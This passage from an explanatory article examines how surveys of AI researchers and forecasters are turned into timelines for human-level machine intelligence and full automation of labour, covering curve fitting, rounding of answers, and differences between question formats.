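Kernel smoothing is the special case of this formula in which Fᵢ(t) is Φ((t − xᵢ)/σ), so everyone's curve is a bell of the same width, centred on their 50% year. In the researcher survey, each person's 10% and 90% answers set the width, so the analyst doesn't choose a bandwidth. The survey's averaged curve is also a forecast, because it shows the average probability that respondents give to HLMI by each date, not just the spread of their 50% years. The 2026 survey of national security practitioners pooled its answers similarly, but with two-sided bell curves.

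### Smooth curves from rounded answers

The averaged curve has no steps, although most of its inputs are round numbers. The method turns each answer into a curve that is wide compared with the gaps between popular answers, so the clusters at round numbers blend together. If every respondent had answered 5, 20 and 50 years, the average would be a single gamma curve, as smooth as one from carefully chosen dates. A smooth curve is therefore not evidence that the method has corrected the rounding.

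Averaging removes one kind of rounding error that remains in the raw median. Someone who rounded 23 years down to 20 adds slightly too much probability at each date, and someone who rounded 17 up to 20 adds slightly too little, so the two errors largely cancel. Rounding still adds a small extra spread to the answers, with a variance of 8.3 for rounding to the nearest ten years. For a wait of 24 years, the lognormal formula for the shift of a median, σ²/2m, then gives 8.3/48 years, or about two months.

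Rounding errors in the same direction don't cancel. Suppose the invented respondent really thinks 4, 16 and 40 years but rounds up to 5, 20 and 50, making each wait 1.25 times as long. Multiplying the waits by a constant multiplies θ by the same constant and leaves k alone, so the fitted curve stretches by a quarter and its median rises from 15.6 to 19.5 years. The curve fits equally well in both cases, and nobody could detect the stretch from the three answers alone. If all respondents stretched their waits by the same factor, the 50% point of the averaged curve would move by that factor too.

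The published curve's 95% confidence band, which the analysts calculate by resampling respondents, doesn't cover a shared error of this kind.

In the real data, the averaged curve for people who named years reaches 50% after 17 years, three years before the raw median of 20. Rounding may explain part of the difference, since some people who answered 20 were probably thinking of a shorter wait. But averaging probabilities can move the 50% point even when nobody rounds, so the three-year gap doesn't measure the effect of rounding.

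### Do the fitting choices matter?

A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can match two points exactly but usually not three. Adamczewski plotted the fits for individual respondents and found that the typical fit was acceptable but more than 15% were extremely poor. In the worst cases, the curve went through two points and missed the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point.

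One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. That turns odds of 9 to 1 into odds of about 7,000 to 1. Squared error treats this miss as no worse than turning 50% into 60%, because both are off by ten points. Adamczewski prefers log loss,

$$-\sum_{j}\bigl[p_j\ln F(t_j) + (1-p_j)\ln(1-F(t_j))\bigr],$$

which penalises false near-certainty much more heavily. For these two misses, the extra penalty for the first is about 26 times that for the second.

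Answers of "never" cause a related problem. Grace and colleagues enter them as 100 million years, but a gamma curve always rises to 100%. Suppose a respondent answers 20 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and "never" for 90%. A curve that matches the first two answers reaches 98% within 500 years. At 100 million years it is at 100% instead of 90%, an error of only ten points. Any curve slow enough to stay near 90% for that long would miss the other two answers by far more. The best-fitting curve therefore makes HLMI practically certain, despite the "never". This may be why Grace and colleagues found that the exact number they substituted for "never" made no difference.

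Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three of each respondent's points. He also tried log loss and other standard distributions, such as the Weibull. None of these changes changed the average much. He thinks this may be because most of the gamma fits were good enough, but he writes that he still doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small.

A rough check on the fixed-years answers supports him. These respondents gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years, which can be averaged without fitting curves. The average was 34.7% at 20 years and 54.6% at 40. A straight line between those two points reaches 50% after 35 years, and the fitted gamma curves reach it after 34.

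How the analyst combines the curves matters more. If three people give chances of 2%, 5% and 95% by 2060, the mean is 34% and the median is 5%. In every case Adamczewski plotted, the median curve started below the mean curve and later rose above it. The median curve is steeper, so it implies more confidence about the date. The difference is largest for the automation of all occupations. By 2080 and 2100, the respondents' curves cluster near 0% and 100%, and the mean lies in between, where there are few individual forecasts.

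He also considered taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives extreme opinions more weight. If one forecast is 10% and the other drops from 1% to 0.1%, the ordinary average falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, but the geometric one falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. The method fails here because many curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100%, and one such curve is enough to pull the whole result to that extreme. He chose the median instead, with what he calls "very low" confidence that it is an improvement.

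When answers are rounded, taking the median of the respondents' curves brings back the sticking and jumping that averaging removes. The median curve reaches 50% when half of the individual curves have done so. If those curves pass exactly through the answers, this happens at the raw median of the 50% years, which would be exactly 20 years for the people who named years. The effect is weaker in Adamczewski's own results because half of his respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, so their 50% years come from the fitted curves and are seldom round.

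### All tasks or all occupations

The survey asks when machines could do every task (HLMI) and when they could do every occupation (full automation of labour). In all three published rounds, the two forecast dates were more than sixty years apart, although they should be close because an occupation is more or less a set of tasks.

| Round | 10% chance, all tasks | 50% chance, all tasks | 10% chance, all occupations | 50% chance, all occupations | Gap at 50% (years) |
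|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 | 69 |

Grace and colleagues don't know why people give later dates for occupations than for tasks. Only the question about tasks includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations follows others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and one about which job is likely to be among the last automated. Thinking through examples may make people expect automation to take longer. Some people may also count physical work as part of an occupation but not as a task, or answer when employers will adopt the machines, even though the question is only about when they could.

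Rounding cannot produce a gap this large. The raw median times until a 50% chance were 20 and 70 years. Even if everyone had rounded to the nearest ten years in the first case and the nearest fifty in the second, the median beliefs would still be at least 20 years apart.

Smaller differences in wording could also matter. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which surveyed machine-learning researchers in late 2019, defined human-level machine intelligence as the ability to do "every or almost every task" that humans can do. The word "almost" could make a forecast much earlier if people think a few tasks will remain beyond machines for decades.

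Adamczewski treats tasks and occupations as two framings of one question. He combined the answers with equal weight, took the median of the flexible curves, and got a 50% year of 2073. He wants a single figure mainly because readers pick one anyway. Of 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey, seven gave a date for either question. Six of those gave only the date for tasks, and none gave only the date for occupations, which is later.

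| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The table gives 2110 for all occupations, while Grace and colleagues give 2116. Both figures come from gamma curves and a mean, and Adamczewski gives no specific reason for the difference. But he rewrote all the software, because the original analysis relied on notebooks that somebody had to run by hand in an undocumented order. Such changes have moved results before. The 2022 survey's date for all tasks moved from 2059 to 2060 after small changes to the code and data cleaning, and the 2016 survey's date for all occupations is 2138 in the preprint of the 2023 results but 2136 in Grace and colleagues' journal version.

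A small change could shift the 50% year by six years for occupations and not at all for tasks because the two curves have different slopes. Between 2051 and 2110, the average probability for occupations rises by about half a percentage point a year, and it then takes another 733 years to climb from 50% to 80%. A one-point discrepancy in the average therefore moves the 50% year by at least about two years. The curve for tasks rises by nearly two points a year before 2047, so the same discrepancy moves its 50% year much less. The six-year shift for occupations is about as large as the error from decade rounding, but it seems to come from software.

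Adamczewski suggests summarizing the results with the years for a 20% and an 80% chance, 2048 and 2103, instead of the year for a 50% chance. He adds that writers can round these to 2050 and 2100 "without losing anything of value".

### Fixed years and rounded probabilities

A fixed-years question asks respondents for the probability by given years, so their answers can't cluster at round years such as 2050 or "20 years". But this format leads to different forecasts than asking for the years themselves, and people round the probabilities instead.

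In the 2023 survey, the averaged curve for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) reached 50% after 34 years among people asked for the probability by a given year, and after 17 years among people asked for the year at a given probability. Grace and colleagues had assigned the question formats at random, so the two groups should have held similar beliefs. The same effect appeared in 2016 and 2022, and it also appears for single occupations. When people gave the chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043, the median answer was 50%. Among those who instead named the year for a 50% chance, 2043 was the 85th percentile, so most of them named an earlier year.

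Nobody knows which format is more accurate. Grace and colleagues give both equal weight, and the combined curve reaches 50% after 24 years. They average the probabilities rather than the dates, so the result isn't halfway between 17 and 34 years.

The economists Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari found that when people state probabilities, their answers cluster at multiples of 5 and 10 percent, and that many people answer more finely near 0 and 100 than in the middle. The 2023 survey fits this pattern. Apart from multiples of 5, its published percentiles include 2% and 4% for short horizons and 98% for retail salespeople, all close to the ends of the scale. Someone who thinks an event is very unlikely may care about the difference between 1% and 4%, while few people would bother to distinguish 51% from 54%.

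Dividing an error in probability by the slope of the curve converts it to an error in years, so rounded probabilities can be compared with rounded dates. Between 20 and 40 years, the average probability of HLMI rises by about one point a year. A person who rounds to the nearest 10% is off by at most five points, or about five years at that slope. Rounding to the nearest 5% shifts an answer by up to two and a half years. These errors are about as large as those from rounding dates to the nearest ten or five years, and they also cancel if people round up as often as down. With about 840 respondents, rounding to the nearest 10% would then change the average by about a tenth of a point.

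Rounding can matter far more when the 50% point lies beyond the last year in the question. The question on occupations stops at 50 years, and the median answers were 0% for 10 years, 2% for 20 years and 10% for 50 years. For a respondent who gave those answers, the 50% year comes entirely from the shape of the fitted curve. The next table shows the gamma curve through the 20-year and 50-year points if the respondent's belief about 50 years differed slightly from the 10% they wrote.

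| Chance within 20 years | Chance within 50 years | Wait for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | about 220 years |
| 2% | 10% | about 160 years |
| 2% | 12% | about 130 years |

Rounding by two percentage points changes her 50% year by 30 to 60 years. These errors only partly cancel across respondents, because rounding 8% up to 10% moves the date earlier by more than rounding 12% down to 10% moves it later. On average, people who answered this question gave only a 25% chance within 50 years. The published 50% date is about 90 years after the survey, so half of the respondents whose answers produced it never answered a question about a date that late.

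Grace and colleagues also asked people about past progress: how long they had worked in their area of AI, and how much of the progress needed for human-level performance had happened in that time. A person who has worked for five years and seen 20% of the progress would need another 20 years at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far below the 93 years for all occupations. But this method is also very sensitive to rounding. If "20%" could mean anything from 15% to 25%, the remaining wait could be anything from 15 to 28 years.

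The effects of rounding are small beside those of the questions. All the figures below concern a 50% chance.

| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Rounding to the nearest decade, averaged curve | about 0.2 years |
| Rounding to the nearest decade, raw median | up to 5 years either way |
| Rounding up to the next decade | about 5 years later |
| 2023 round instead of 2022, all tasks | 13 years earlier |
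| Fixed years instead of fixed probabilities, all tasks | 17 years later |
| All occupations instead of all tasks | 63 to 69 years later |

Rounding could explain part of the 17-year gap between the formats, but not all of it. Even if one group had rounded its dates by five years and the other had rounded its probabilities by the equivalent of five years in the opposite direction, seven years of the gap would remain.

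### Answer formats in other surveys

Another questionnaire, sent to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, limited the answers differently. It asked for the years with a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI, and people either chose from a list of every year from 2012 to 5000 or ticked "never". The list ruled out vague answers such as "mid-century" but did not discourage round ones, and the median year for a 90% chance was 2075. Because "never" was a separate option, analysts at least did not have to turn it into a number.

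The Forecasting Research Institute asks one of its panels a separate question about whether artificial general intelligence will ever arrive. The panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting competitions. In April and May 2026, panellists gave the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. They then forecast the year, assuming that this happens. The system would have to be on sale, cost at most five times as much as human labour, and outperform highly skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work.

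According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. If it does, the experts' combined forecast is a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The year 2050 is easy to misread because it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree by 2100. The overall chance by 2050 is only half of 80%, or 40%. An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 62.5%, which is reached in about 2057, halfway between the 2050 and 2065 figures. This estimate is rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. Still, the two readings differ by seven years, which is more than decade rounding could shift a median.

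Whether 2050 reflects rounding depends on how the Institute combined the experts' forecasts. A median of the experts' own 50% years would tend to fall on a round year, while a pooled curve could reach 50% in any year. The summary of the 2026 results doesn't include the method. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's main report, has an appendix on estimating pooled distributions, which suggests that the Institute used a pooled curve. The 25% year, 2039, also looks more like a point on a curve than a popular answer, although it could also be the midpoint between two experts' answers.
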